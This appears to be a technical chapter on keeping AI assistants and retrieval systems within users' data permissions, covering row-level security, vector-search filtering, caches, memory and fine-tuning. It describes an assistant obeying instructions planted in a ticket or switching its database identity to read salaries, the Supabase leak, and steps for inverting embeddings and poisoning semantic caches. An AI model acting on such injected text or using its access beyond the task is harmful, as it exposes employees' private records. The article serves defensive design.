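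Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service, requires both a role for the calling application and a separate token for the user before a query can return a protected document. If the service can't check the permissions, for example because the directory it depends on is down, it returns an error instead of partly filtered results, so the user may have to wait for an answer but doesn't receive someone else's records.

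Token exchange helps only if the resulting identity is specific enough for the database's access rules. Snowflake now lets authorised people generate short-lived tokens to connect to its PostgreSQL service as a particular database user. If all the managers shared a database user called `manager`, the firm's row rule couldn't distinguish Ben from the others.

Many applications have thousands of users and no separate database login for each. They often connect under one account and put the person's name in a session variable, a setting stored on the connection. The firm's row rule then has to read that setting:

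```
CREATE POLICY who_reads ON staff FOR SELECT
  USING (manager = current_setting('app.asker', true)
         OR current_setting('app.asker', true) = 'ana');
```

The shared account must not be exempt from row-level security. If the application has never set a name on the connection, the variable is null and the query returns no rows, which is the safe way to fail. But the variable affects only the row rule. Table and column grants still belong to the shared account, so the database can't use them to show Ana a column and hide it from Ben.

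This method also assumes that the person asking can't change the variable. That's true on the firm's old web page, but not when a model writes the SQL, because PostgreSQL lets ordinary users change custom settings. The model could switch the connection to Ana's name because Ben asked it to or because it followed text in a ticket. Requiring read-only queries doesn't reliably prevent this, since a SELECT statement can call a function that changes the setting. Where a model can write arbitrary SQL, the name should come from the login or something else the query can't change.

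Connection pools make another error possible. Opening a database connection takes time, so applications usually keep a few open and lend one to each request. Suppose Ana asks a question and the application sets her name for the whole database session. When her request ends, the connection goes back to the pool with her name still set. Ben's request gets that connection next, but a bug skips the step that should replace her name with his. The database then runs Ben's query with Ana's permissions and returns 1,000 rows.

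The application can avoid this by setting the name only for the current transaction, so that PostgreSQL discards it when the transaction ends. The setting and the query must be in the same transaction, because some pools may otherwise send them over different connections. Engineers could easily miss this kind of bug when they run the two-database test, since a tester who logs in alone as Ben will reuse only Ben's connections. To catch it, they need to have Ana and Ben ask questions at the same time, with more requests than connections, and make some requests fail halfway through.

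### Limits of passing identity through

Passing the user's identity to the database would not necessarily have stopped the Supabase attack. If the developer was allowed to read the table of tokens, an assistant running with the developer's permissions could have read it too. Likewise, if Ana asks for a list of tickets and the assistant follows instructions in Cleo's ticket, it can read every salary, because its queries run with Ana's permissions and she is allowed to see them all. The assistant is still a confused deputy, but now it is misusing Ana's authority. Listing tickets doesn't require access to salaries, so the firm could run that task with permission to read only tickets, even when Ana asks.

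Even when a query runs with the right user's permissions, other checks can rely on the wrong identity. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8* (2026) reports a flaw of this kind in Supabase's own SQL assistant. The assistant ran its tools with the user's token, but a separate check looked at the organisation named in the request to decide whether data could be shared with an AI model. A user could name an organisation that had agreed to sharing while querying a project that belonged to one that had not. The assistant would then include the second organisation's rows in a prompt to OpenAI.

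A single assistant can also mix these arrangements. Snowflake's *Access control and authentication* explains that an agent's custom tools may run with owner's or caller's rights, depending on how each procedure is defined. A reviewer who confirms that Ben's login reaches the agent still has to check the rights used by every tool the agent can call.

Row and column rules also stop applying once the data leaves the database. Palantir's *Access control propagation* distinguishes them from mandatory controls, which stay attached to data as people copy it and derive new data from it. Of two features that Snowflake released in preview in November 2026, one shares a map by rerunning its query with the viewer's permissions, and the other shares an HTML report as a snapshot, which recipients can read without access to the tables behind it. If Ana shares her salary analysis as a report, Ben can read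 figures in it that his own database permissions would block.

The indexing program runs before anyone has asked a question, so it can't use the asker's permissions. The search has to apply them later.

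## Filtering search results by permission

The vector index used to answer Ben's question needs its own permission check because `who_reads` doesn't apply to it. If the indexing program stored only each record's text and embedding, the index has no fields that a permission rule could check. Anyone who can send a query can then search for Dana's last raise and get back any of the 1,000 records.

Embeddings don't record who may read a text, because that isn't part of its meaning. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), which studies retrieval from company filings, similarly notes that similarity search alone can't restrict results to text belonging to one company. This problem was serious in its collection of 508,714 chunks from 5,210 companies, even for questions that normally suit similarity search. Some researchers try to build access control into the embeddings, but the usual remedy is to store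 permissions beside each chunk as ordinary data.

### Permissions on chunks

When the indexing program splits a document into chunks, each chunk should inherit the document's ACL, or at least carry an identifier that lets software look up the ACL. The system should not let anyone read a chunk that has neither. *Securing Knowledge Retrieval using SpiceDB and ReBAC*, Maheshwar's tutorial on the website of the vector-database company Pinecone, uses an identifier.

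For a personnel record, the ACL lists the employee's manager and Ana, but it doesn't restrict access by column. Neither Ana nor Ben may read bank account numbers. If the indexing program writes out the whole row as text, the account number goes into a chunk that both may read, so the program has to drop that column before it creates the chunk.

Many ACLs depend on something outside the document. In an example from OpenFGA, an open-source permission service, anyone who can view a folder can read every document inside it. Adding a viewer to the folder changes who can read those documents without changing the documents, so an indexing program that looks only for edited files would miss the change.

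Documents of mixed sensitivity are harder to filter. Suppose Ana writes a pay review that contains general rules for all managers and an appendix of individual salaries for HR. A single ACL either hides the rules from managers or shows them the appendix. Ana can split the file, or the firm can give each section its own ACL and have the indexing program cut at the section boundaries. However, neighbouring chunks commonly share some text to preserve context, and if this overlap crosses a section boundary, a few salaries end up in a chunk that managers may read. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026), for example, uses 300-token chunks that share 50 tokens with their neighbours. A chunk that combines several sources, such as a summary, should be readable only by people who may read all of them.

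### Four designs

Once the chunks have ACLs, the firm has to decide where to apply them. The last column of the table is the test for noninterference.

| Design | What the model receives | Can hidden records change Ben's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter before the search | Permitted chunks | No, if the search uses only permitted chunks |
| Filter after the search, before the model reads | Permitted chunks, sometimes none | Yes, by pushing permitted chunks out of the results |
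| Separate index for each group | Permitted chunks | No, if every member may read everything in the index |
| Model or output filter withholds | Every chunk the search found | Yes |

### Filtering after the search

OpenFGA describes filtering afterwards as the most common approach. The index returns the chunks closest to the question, the application asks the permission service about each one, and only the permitted chunks go to the model. No hidden text reaches the model, but there may be very little left for it to read. Suppose a user may read 2% of the chunks, and permission is unrelated to similarity:

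```
readable chunks expected in the top 10   = 10 × 0.02 = 0.2
chance that none of the 10 is readable   = 0.98^10 ≈ 82%
chunks to fetch in order to expect 10    = 10 / 0.02 = 500
```

The last line is a general rule from *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues, 2026), which divides the number of results wanted by the fraction that passes the filter. Fetching that many chunks yields enough readable ones only on average. With 500 chunks, the user gets ten or more readable ones slightly more than half the time, and 95% confidence takes about 780. OpenFGA's guide suggests fetching two or three times the target. For this user, 30 chunks would contain 0.6 readable ones on average, so the advice suits people who may read at least a third of the index. Ben may read 1% of the personnel records, so by the general rule the application should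 fetch all 1,000.

In practice, whether a user may read a chunk is often related to how similar it is to the question. Most of Ben's questions are about his own team, whose records are probably closer to the question than other people's. If he may read a fifth of the nearby chunks, fetching 50 is enough. If he asks about finance, he might not be allowed to read any of them. *An In-Depth Study of Filter-Agnostic Vector Search on a PostgreSQL Database System* (Lu, Caminal and colleagues, 2026) notes that the right number to fetch is hard to predict, and that fetching too many or too few reduces speed or quality. The alternative is to keep fetching until enough permitted chunks turn up. The paper describes this as the de facto choice in systems based on pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL.

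Fetching a fixed number of results and then filtering them by permission fails the noninterference condition. Suppose the application fetches ten records, and the record for the Dana on Ben's team is the fourth closest to his question. If HR adds ten closer records that Ben isn't allowed to see, Dana's record drops out and the assistant tells Ben it found nothing. Ben could also use this deliberately. If his own note about restructuring in finance disappears from the results when he asks about that subject, he can infer that hidden documents on it have been added.

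An exact search that continues until it has ten permitted chunks doesn't have this problem, because it returns the same ten however many hidden chunks lie between them. It takes longer when there are many hidden chunks, so the response time can still leak information about them.

### Filtering before the search

The application can instead look up which documents Ben may read and search only those. In Maheshwar's version, the application queries SpiceDB, an open-source permission system, for the IDs of all documents a user may view, and passes the list to the index as a filter.

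With ten records, the software can compare the question with each one. This search doesn't use hidden records, so it satisfies the noninterference condition. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, found that such a scan is faster than a specialised index for small collections, with the crossover in their tests between 2,600 and 3,000 vectors. The firm could therefore scan its personnel records even for Ana, who may read all 1,000.

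Larger collections usually need an approximate index. A common type, HNSW, links each vector to some of its neighbours, and a search follows these links towards the question. Amanbayev and colleagues explain that when the software filters before the search, it lists the permitted vectors in advance, but the search still passes through hidden ones because the permitted vectors alone may not be connected. It only leaves the hidden vectors out of the results. Hidden data can therefore affect which permitted records the search reaches.

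Han and colleagues measured recall, the share of the ten closest permitted vectors that a search finds, on a million vectors. Indexes containing only permitted vectors had a recall of at least 0.99. With a single shared index whose results were filtered afterwards, recall fell to between 0.90 and 0.93 when the question didn't come from data the user could read. Recall stayed below 0.40 with ACORN-1, a method that filters while it moves through a shared graph. Strictly, this breaks noninterference. An attacker would probably find the effect too noisy to learn much from, but none of these studies tested that.

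Filtering can also slow searches. In a comparison by Lu and colleagues, searches in pgvector took up to ten times as long as the same algorithm in a standalone library, partly because the database keeps the columns it filters on in the table, not in the index, so each candidate needs a second lookup. In some of their main tests, which used 5 to 10 million vectors, filtering first and scanning what remained was faster only when less than 0.01% of the vectors (at most 1,000) passed the filter. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025), a benchmark of several methods, found that filtering after the search tends to slow down more quickly than other methods as fewer items pass.

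Some of the lost recall is avoidable. Amanbayev and colleagues found that PostgreSQL's query planner often chose an approximate search when an exact one would have taken about as long and had full recall. Milvus, a specialised vector database, had more stable recall under strict filters, partly because it switched to exact search.

If the firm keeps its embeddings in PostgreSQL, it can set a row-level security policy on the table of chunks so that the database filters the results. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences, cites a test in which row-level security reduced leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. If 0.2% is the share of queries that leaked, a system still leaking at that rate would show no leaks in about 14% of such tests. The database's check on every row is therefore a better reason to trust the design than the test result.

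### Separate indexes for each group

Han and colleagues call an index pure for a role if people with that role are allowed to read every vector in it. A search of a pure index needs no filter and satisfies the noninterference condition, as long as the firm sends each person's search to the right index.

The drawback is duplication. In three test collections with 64 to 87 roles, keeping one pure index per role took 5.3 to 15.1 times as much storage as a single index. Han and colleagues generated the permissions artificially, so a real firm's figure could be quite different. Each of the firm's personnel records has two readers, Ana and the employee's manager, so separate indexes would hold 2,000 entries instead of 1,000.

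Han and colleagues' own design, VEDA, copies some groups of vectors and merges others to stay within a storage limit. With 10% extra storage, it answered queries on average between 2.2 and 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE, an earlier method that also builds several indexes. The merged indexes can contain vectors that some users aren't allowed to read, so VEDA has to filter those users' results, and the strict guarantee no longer holds for them. Separate indexes lose their advantage for users who can read nearly everything. For users with access to more than 80% of the data, Han and colleagues used a single shared index with a filter.

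### Asking a model to withhold

A firm can also let the search return everything and ask a model to withhold what the user shouldn't see. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested a version with several checks. One model call judges whether a question suits the user's role, and the system adds the role to the search text to steer the search towards suitable documents. After the model writes an answer, a separate program checks it against the documents, and another model call judges whether the user may see the answer.

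The documents were 603 spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, each restricted to certain character classes, such as wizards or clerics. Lorenzo and colleagues wrote 389 questions, of which the system should have blocked 261. With the best of four open models, the system correctly decided whether to block a question 85% of the time. Based on the reported precision and recall, it let through about 24 of the 261 forbidden questions and blocked about 35 of the 128 legitimate ones.

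With the same model, a coded filter that matched the user's class against each spell's tags was right 91% of the time and let through only about 5 forbidden questions. Even these figures understate how well the filter worked, because some of the errors occurred when the search missed a relevant document and others when the model answered from its own knowledge of the game. No document filter can prevent the second kind of error, which violates the premise that nothing else the model draws on depends on hidden data. A public model wouldn't know the firm's salaries, so it couldn't reveal them from its own knowledge.

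These were small models, and a current model would probably do better. But an attacker can keep rephrasing a question. If each attempt independently had a 9% chance of success, ten attempts would give the attacker about a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that the recall of another filter, for confidential business documents, fell to 74.35% when questions left out the project's name. Lorenzo and colleagues say that ARBITER's error rate may be unacceptable for classified documents or tightly regulated financial firms. ARBITER could still be useful as an extra check behind a coded filter.

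### Stale permissions

An ACL stored in the index is a copy, so it can be out of date. Suppose the firm synchronises the index every night at 02:00, and each run takes an hour. At 09:00 on Monday, the Dana on Ben's team moves to another manager. PostgreSQL hides her row from Ben immediately, but the index may keep listing him as a reader until 03:00 on Tuesday, 18 hours later.

The worst case is a change just after a run has read the record:

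```
longest delay = time between starts + length of a run
              = 24 hours + 1 hour = 25 hours
```

A change made at a random time waits an average of 12 hours for the next run to start, then up to an hour for the run to reach it. One failed run adds another 24 hours. If the firm synchronised every 15 minutes and each run took two minutes, the longest delay would be 17 minutes.

The harm also depends on whether the run updates text and permissions together. If it does, Ben can find only an old version of Dana's record, which he was allowed to read when the program copied it. If the firm updates text every hour but permissions only at night, he can read the salary her new manager gave her that afternoon.

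Checking permissions at the time of the question can remove the delay. In Maheshwar's demonstration, a user, Kim, asks how many paid holidays she has and gets the answer. Maheshwar then deletes her permission to view the document, and the assistant can no longer answer the question, although nothing in the index has changed. This works because the permission service holds the current permissions. If the documents come from another system, such as Google Drive or SharePoint, OpenFGA relies on a synchronisation program to copy their permissions into the service, which brings back the delay.

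A more direct solution for the personnel records is for the application to look up the search results in `staff` as Ben and give the model only the rows that PostgreSQL returns. The application then uses the index only to choose which records to look up, so both the permissions and the text are current.

Revoking access takes more work with separate indexes, because somebody has to remove the actual vectors. Han and colleagues warn that removing a role's vectors from a shared graph can break the links that searches follow and force a full rebuild. They leave continuous revocation as an open problem for VEDA.

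### Counts and ranking statistics

Even when the user is allowed to see every returned chunk, hidden documents can affect the number and order of the results. Hiding how many results the filter removed doesn't help if Ben knows that the assistant always fetches ten chunks and can count the sources it cites.

Many systems combine vector search with keyword search, which gives rare words more weight. A simple formula for the weight is the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. Suppose "severance" appears in only one of the 1,000 personnel records, and Ben may read it. HR then adds the word to 49 hidden records:

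```
before: ln(1000 / 1)  ≈ 6.9
after:  ln(1000 / 50) ≈ 3.0
```

The score of Ben's record for that word falls by more than half, although neither the record nor his question has changed. If the application displays scores, he can estimate how many hidden records contain the word. Hiding the scores makes this harder, but he can still search for "severance" with another word and see whether the order of his own records changes. To prevent this, the search has to calculate the weights only from documents he is permitted to see, or take them from a fixed outside collection. Vector indexes that cluster similar vectors have a related problem if they calculate the clusters from everyone's data.

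### From a permitted record to a forbidden one

After the vector search, some systems look for related chunks in a knowledge graph, a network that links chunks to the people, places and organisations they mention. Suppose the record for the Dana on Ben's team mentions the Lisbon office. The vector search correctly returns her record. The graph search then follows the link from her record to "Lisbon office", and from there to every other record that mentions it, including the one for the Dana in finance. If the software checked permissions only during the vector search, the finance record goes into Ben's context.

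Thornton compares the graph search, which can read the entire graph, to a confused deputy. Chunks in such graphs inherit their documents' labels, but entries for people and places usually have no labels because they appear in documents with different readers.

Thornton tested the problem on 1,000 artificial documents belonging to four departments. Vector search with a filter on department and sensitivity leaked nothing in 350 ordinary questions. When he added graph search without checking permissions again, the system retrieved forbidden material for 334 of the 350 questions, on average 16 of the roughly 110 items in the context, even though no attacker had planted anything. Every leak took two steps, from a chunk to something it mentioned and then to another chunk. Dates and sums of money were enough to connect documents, so removing the shared names that Thornton had deliberately included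 would not have stopped the leaks.

With real documents, the same design leaked in 139 of 200 questions about 50,000 e-mails from the energy company Enron, and in 17 of 200 about American companies' annual reports. These figures probably overstate the harm, because Thornton counted anything from another department as a leak, even if he had labelled it "public", as he had 92% of the Enron e-mails. But some forbidden material did reach the answers when he passed the contexts to three language models.

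Checking every item that the graph search returned reduced the leaks to zero in all three collections and took less than a millisecond. In the artificial test, the check also reduced the context from 110 items to 56, although only 16 had been forbidden, because it discarded every unlabelled person and place. Thornton suggests labelling each person and place with the departments whose documents mention it, and applying the strict check only to chunks, but he didn't test this.

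His check runs after the graph search has finished. He considers this as secure as stopping the search at forbidden items, and by his measure it is, because no forbidden item gets through. But it fails the stricter standard of noninterference, because the graph search stops after 100 items and hidden records can take places that would otherwise go to records Ben may read. Stopping at each forbidden item without counting it towards the limit would avoid this.

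Both versions depend on correct labels. Thornton's check still stopped every leak when he randomly changed up to 5% of the sensitivity labels, mainly because the department labels remained correct. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that defences for this kind of retrieval remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of document labels are wrong.

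## Embeddings, caches and other copies of the data

Checking every search result keeps hidden data out of Ben's answer only if the assistant has no other source of that data. This is the third premise of the noninterference proof, and an ordinary assistant can violate it by reusing an answer it wrote for Ana, loading notes from an earlier conversation, or running on a model that the firm trained on everyone's records. Other copies never affect what Ben sees, but outsiders such as a thief with a backup of the index or staff at the company that hosts the model may be able to read them directly.

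None of the database's protections automatically extends to these copies. Disk encryption covers an index only if the index is on the same encrypted disk. The rule `who_reads` applies only to queries on `staff`, and deleting a row doesn't delete text that software has already copied from it.

| Copy | Who can read it unless the firm adds a rule | What it takes to erase one employee |
|---|---|---|
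| Embeddings in a separate index | Anyone who can query the index or read its files | Removing her vector from the index, the disk and the backups |
| Stored prompts and answers | Anyone with access to the chat store | Finding every conversation that mentions her |
| Cached answers | Anyone whose question matches | Emptying the cache or waiting for entries to expire |
| Conversation memory | Anyone for whom the assistant loads it | Finding every note about her |
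| Text sent to an outside model provider | The provider | Whatever the provider's terms allow |
| Weights trained on the records | Anyone who may use the model | Retraining without her records |

A firm can avoid some of this work by keeping embeddings, chats and cached answers in PostgreSQL with the original data. The same disk encryption then covers them, administrators can write grants and row-level security policies for them, and the database can delete an embedding together with its record. This doesn't help with trained weights or text held by a provider.

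### Recovering text from embeddings

The numbers in an embedding mean nothing to a human reader, so developers often assume that they hide the text. Embedding inversion is the recovery of the text from those numbers. The best-known method, Vec2Text, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023, works by repeated correction:

1. The attacker runs millions of public texts through the embedding model and trains a second model to guess a text from its embedding.
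2. Given a stolen embedding, this second model writes a first guess.
3. The attacker embeds the guess. A third model receives the stolen embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between them and the guess itself, and writes a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats the third step until the guess's embedding stops getting closer to the stolen one.

The attacker needs the stolen embedding and a way to call the embedding model, which any customer of a commercial service has.

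Early attacks on embeddings recovered words but not their order. A 2020 attack recovered 50% to 70% of a sentence's words, according to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026). Vec2Text later recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), Seputis, Li and colleagues repeated that test with the published models and got 94%. For texts of about 81 tokens, using a different embedding model, they recovered only 8% exactly, though the guesses still shared most of their words with the originals.

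The method also works on newer commercial embeddings. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. They recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones exactly, ignoring capital letters and spacing, from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small embeddings. The figures for Mistral's embedding model were 18.5% and 31.6%. The health-related instructions may have been easier to recover because many had similar wording. These rates don't show that newer embeddings are safer than those of 2023, because Elaasar and Lopes used different texts and a less thorough search, with at most five corrections. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five graphics processors.

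Inversion works best on text about as long as a personnel record written out in a sentence or two. An attacker would probably recover only the gist of a 300-token chunk. Numbers also seem harder to recover than names. In one test on invented clinical records, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (*Ghost Vectors*, 2026) recovered half of the patients' surnames but no dates of birth or record numbers. Someone who stole Dana's embedding might therefore learn her name more easily than her exact salary. The firm shouldn't rely on this, because Seputis and colleagues recovered 36% of weak passwords exactly from an older OpenAI model's embeddings.

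Some newer attacks need much less preparation. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) recovers the main content of a text without training an inverter for each embedding model. *ALGEN* (2025) describes an attack that partially reconstructs text from a few leaked samples and improves sharply as the number rises to 1,000. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), all the reconstruction attacks it surveys need either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. But denying attackers both may not be enough, because *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) translates embeddings from one model's numerical space into another's before inverting them. In a test on 50 tweets, some information leaked for every pair of models.

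Adding a little random noise to each embedding defeats the standard attack while barely affecting search. The attack compares the stolen embedding with the embedding of guessed text, and if both are noisy, the errors accumulate. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) got around this in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* by first removing the noise with a model trained without any clean embeddings. Their reconstructions scored about two and a half times as high as the standard attack's on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. The attacker has to know roughly how strong the noise is, but can estimate this to within about 1% by embedding the same text ten times.

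Evidence is mixed on whether compressing embeddings protects the source text. Seputis and colleagues found that storing each number in 8 bits cut the attack's BLEU score by more than half on four of five datasets, with almost no loss of search quality. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that an attack on 8-bit embeddings kept 93% of its quality by another measure. Their reconstructions were much rougher even without compression, so compression may remove the fine detail needed for a close copy but leave the gist. The safest course, which Elaasar and Lopes recommend, is to give embeddings the access controls and retention rules that suit the source text.

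### Deleted embeddings

Suppose Dana in finance leaves and asks the firm to erase her record, as European data-protection law may entitle her to do. The firm deletes her row and sends a delete command for her embedding to the vector index. Searches no longer return the embedding, but it may still be on the disk. HNSW indexes often only mark a vector as deleted, because removing it would break the links that searches follow.

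Chakraborttii and colleagues stored 5,000 embeddings in each of three systems and deleted 500, or marked them for deletion. ChromaDB reported that the records were gone, but all 500 vectors were still in its index file, essentially unchanged. The index type they used in FAISS, a search library, has no delete function. The evidence for Weaviate is weaker because they couldn't read its files directly, but its storage grew after the deletions.

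They then inverted some of the deleted vectors, recovering 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the place names in 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people. The same ready-made inverter recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes or from OpenAI embeddings, so an attacker may need an inverter trained for similar text and the right embedding model. But an attacker who copies the index can keep it until a better method appears.

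Deleted vectors can also affect searches, which is a problem for the third premise. In a test using questions close to deleted vectors, 95% of the nearest results differed from those returned after the vectors were actually removed.

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the vectors and destroying the key when someone requests deletion. This reduced recovery of the deleted data to zero and took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors. The firm has to keep the key somewhere else, because ordinary deletion can leave it readable on disk, as can happen in SQLite, a common small database. Chakraborttii and colleagues also warn that rebuilding an index does not erase copies made earlier. Encrypting vectors only at the moment of deletion does not erase them either, so a firm that wants to erase data from its backups has to encrypt the vectors before it makes them.

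### Access control by secret geometry

Some researchers want to build permissions into the embeddings, so that a firm could use a vector index run by a provider it doesn't trust. The firm's own server holds a secret transformation for each set of documents with the same access rule. It transforms every embedding before storing it and does the same to each question, so questions end up close to documents under the same rule and far from others.

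Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, tested two such schemes, a combination of them, and a related form of encryption. They distinguish four properties:

- Isolation means that a question under one policy retrieves no documents from another.
- Confidentiality means that someone who sees a stored vector can't easily recover the original embedding.
- Forgery resistance means that someone can't construct a question that works under a policy they have no right to use.
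- Membership hiding means that someone who sees the stored vectors can't tell which policy each one belongs to.

One way to achieve isolation is to rotate each embedding and attach an anchor, a block of extra numbers that is the same for every document under a policy. Let q and e be the embeddings of a question and a document, each of length 1. R and R′ are the rotations for two policies, and M is the length of the anchor. Anchors for different policies are perpendicular, so they add nothing to each other's similarity scores. The scores are then:

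```
same policy:         q·e + M²        ≥  M² − 1
different policies:  (Rq)·(R′e) + 0  ≤  1
```

The limits follow because the product of two vectors of length 1 is always between −1 and 1. Every permitted document ranks above every forbidden one if M² − 1 is greater than 1, that is, if M², the squared length of the anchor, is greater than 2. The system then rescales each vector to length 1, which divides both scores by 1 + M² and leaves the order unchanged.

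The condition guarantees only the order of the results. If Ben's policy covers ten records and the application asks for twelve results, the last two can come from other policies. A minimum score would exclude them. With M² = 3, for example, permitted documents score at least 0.5 after rescaling, and forbidden ones at most 0.25. The tests would not have revealed this problem, because each policy covered 400 documents.

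Isolation worked in the tests. Every question retrieved at least one unauthorised document without the transformations, and none did with them. The other three properties did not hold. The attacks on confidentiality and forgery resistance used aligned pairs, each made up of an original embedding and its transformed version. With 200 to 400 pairs, an attacker could undo the transformation well enough to reproduce at least 80% of the original top ten results, and could then try to invert the recovered embeddings into text. Forging questions to the same standard took between 200 and 1,800 pairs.

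These two attacks depend on strong assumptions. The attacker must be a registered user who conspires with the index provider and gets aligned pairs for documents he isn't allowed to read. To use forged questions, he must also be able to send them to the index without going through the firm's server. Nouyep and colleagues present this as a test of how much protection would remain, not as a normal situation. A policy covering only Ben's ten records couldn't supply several hundred pairs. But one scheme uses the same rotation for every policy, so an attacker could learn it from his own documents and would need only one pair from the target policy.

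A standard clustering program grouped the stored vectors by policy almost perfectly, without any pairs or conspiracy. A provider could use this to sort the firm's 1,000 records into teams and count them without reading any names. The schemes may be useful as an additional barrier, but the firm's server still has to check each question, and the provider may still learn a good deal.

### Cached answers

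A cache stores answers so that the assistant doesn't have to repeat the same work. Suppose it files each answer under the question alone. Ana asks, "When did Dana last get a raise?" and the assistant gives her the dates for both Danas. An hour later, Ben asks the same question. The cache finds a match and gives him Ana's answer. The rule `who_reads` doesn't hide the second date from him, because no query reaches the database.

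Ben may get Ana's cached answer even if he words his question differently, because a semantic cache compares the embeddings of questions and reuses an answer when they are close enough. Microsoft's *llm semantic cache lookup policy* describes such a cache. Developers can separate its entries by user or group, but they don't have to. The documentation's example separates them by the caller's subscription, so if the assistant makes all its calls under one subscription, Ana and Ben still share a cache.

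Microsoft also recommends that the cache ignore system messages (the developer's instructions to the model) when it compares prompts. If an assistant identifies the user or supplies the retrieved records only in the system message, the cache ignores the information that distinguishes one request from another.

A safe key has to include everything that can change what the asker is allowed to see:

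```
unsafe:  question
safe:    asker + question + permissions version + data version
```

If the Dana on Ben's team moves to another manager, the permissions version changes, and Ben's cached answers about her no longer match his requests. Without version numbers, Ben can keep getting an old answer until it expires. The example in Microsoft's documentation keeps entries for 60 seconds, which limits how long this can last. A role is a safe cache key only if everyone in that role can see the same data. "Manager" would not work here, because each manager may read a different team's data.

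The firm could instead run the search every time and reuse only the model's answer, with the exact context as the cache key. Two people would share an answer only if the model would have received identical text for both. This saves less money, because the software still has to search the index and check permissions. It also leaves a timing leak, since Ben can infer from an unusually fast answer that somebody has already asked the same question about the same records. Giving each person a separate cache removes that signal.

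Separate caches also stop an attack in which one user plants an answer for another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, generated prompts that the cache matched to a victim's question even though they had a different meaning. The cache then gave the victim the answer to the attacker's prompt. The attack achieved a hit rate of 86% without access to the inner workings of the cache's embedding model. Stricter matching makes such collisions less likely, but it also means the cache can answer fewer ordinary questions. Separate caches reduce reuse too, because Ben can no longer get a harmless answer that the assistant has already written for a colleague.

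### Memory and stored conversations

Many assistants keep notes from past conversations and later add relevant ones to the context. If Ana and Ben share one store of notes, a note from Ana's salary review can appear in Ben's answer, just as a cached answer can. Bodea and colleagues list users' prompts as a separate source of leaks because a system may later reveal what somebody typed.

Giving each person a separate memory prevents that leak, but a note can remain after the person loses access to the records behind it. Suppose Ben's assistant noted Dana's salary while she was on his team, and she has since left it. Ben may well remember the figure, but the firm may still want the assistant to stop repeating it. Each note therefore needs a link to the records it came from, so that the software can check whether Ben still has access to them before adding the note to the context. The same links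 help the firm find the notes when Dana asks it to erase her data.

Stored conversations also need their own permission check. Tom's Guide's *Meta AI was leaking chatbot prompts and answers to unauthorized users* reports a flaw that let users of Meta's chatbot read other people's private prompts and the answers. A security researcher reported the flaw in December 2024, and Meta fixed it in January 2025. With a similar flaw, an assistant could filter every search correctly and still expose salaries through its chat history. Firms may also have reasons to keep prompts as evidence, so they can't always delete them all immediately.

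### Text sent to a model provider

Encryption can protect a prompt on its way to an outside model provider, but the provider ordinarily has to decrypt it before the model can process it. From then on, the database has no control over the text. The provider's terms and the firm's settings determine whether the provider keeps the text, for how long, who can read it and whether it is used for training. If the firm deletes Dana's row, it also has to find out whether the provider still holds prompts containing data from that row.

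Filtering by permission limits what each prompt contains, but not what the provider receives in total. Ben's questions may send the provider ten records, and another manager's questions ten more. Over a year, the provider could receive nearly all 1,000 records, although Ana is the only employee allowed to read them all.

The firm can prevent this by running the models itself. Palanisamy and colleagues describe systems that search and write answers entirely on local devices, and others that keep the full collection on the device but send the selected passages to a model in the cloud. Phones and other small devices have little room for large indexes or capable models. A firm with its own servers has fewer such limits but has to pay for and maintain them.

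### Weights trained on the firm's documents

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a set of documents, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. If those documents include Dana's salary, no row rule can separate it from the rest of the weights afterwards. The model might repeat the salary word for word, or reveal it in a paraphrase that an output filter misses.

Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every document in its training data. They argue that differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can influence a model, is not enough. It still allows some leakage, and the information an employee is not allowed to see may be spread over many related records.

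Suppose the firm has four documents:

| Document | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Managers' handbook | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviews of Ben's team | Yes | Yes | No |
| Salary table | Yes | No | No |

The more documents the firm includes, the fewer people may use the model:

| Training documents | Who may use the model | People × documents |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday rules | Ana, Ben and Cleo | 3 × 1 = 3 |
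| Everything except the salary table | Ana and Ben | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| All four | Ana | 1 × 4 = 4 |

If the administrator has decided who should use the model, the software only has to select the documents that all of those users may read. Otherwise, Bhatt and colleagues look for the largest product in the last column, which here gives a model for Ana and Ben. Finding the best combination is very slow for large collections, so they use a shortcut. For each distinct ACL, the software finds all the documents that everyone on the list may read, then adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. Starting from the handbook's list, it selects three documents and finds nobody to add. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, which lets firms fine-tune models on their own data, includes an initial version of this method.

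A model trained under the rule satisfies the third premise, because it wasn't trained on records hidden from its users. The rule also applies if the firm fine-tunes its embedding model, since documents hidden from Ben could otherwise affect the order of his search results.

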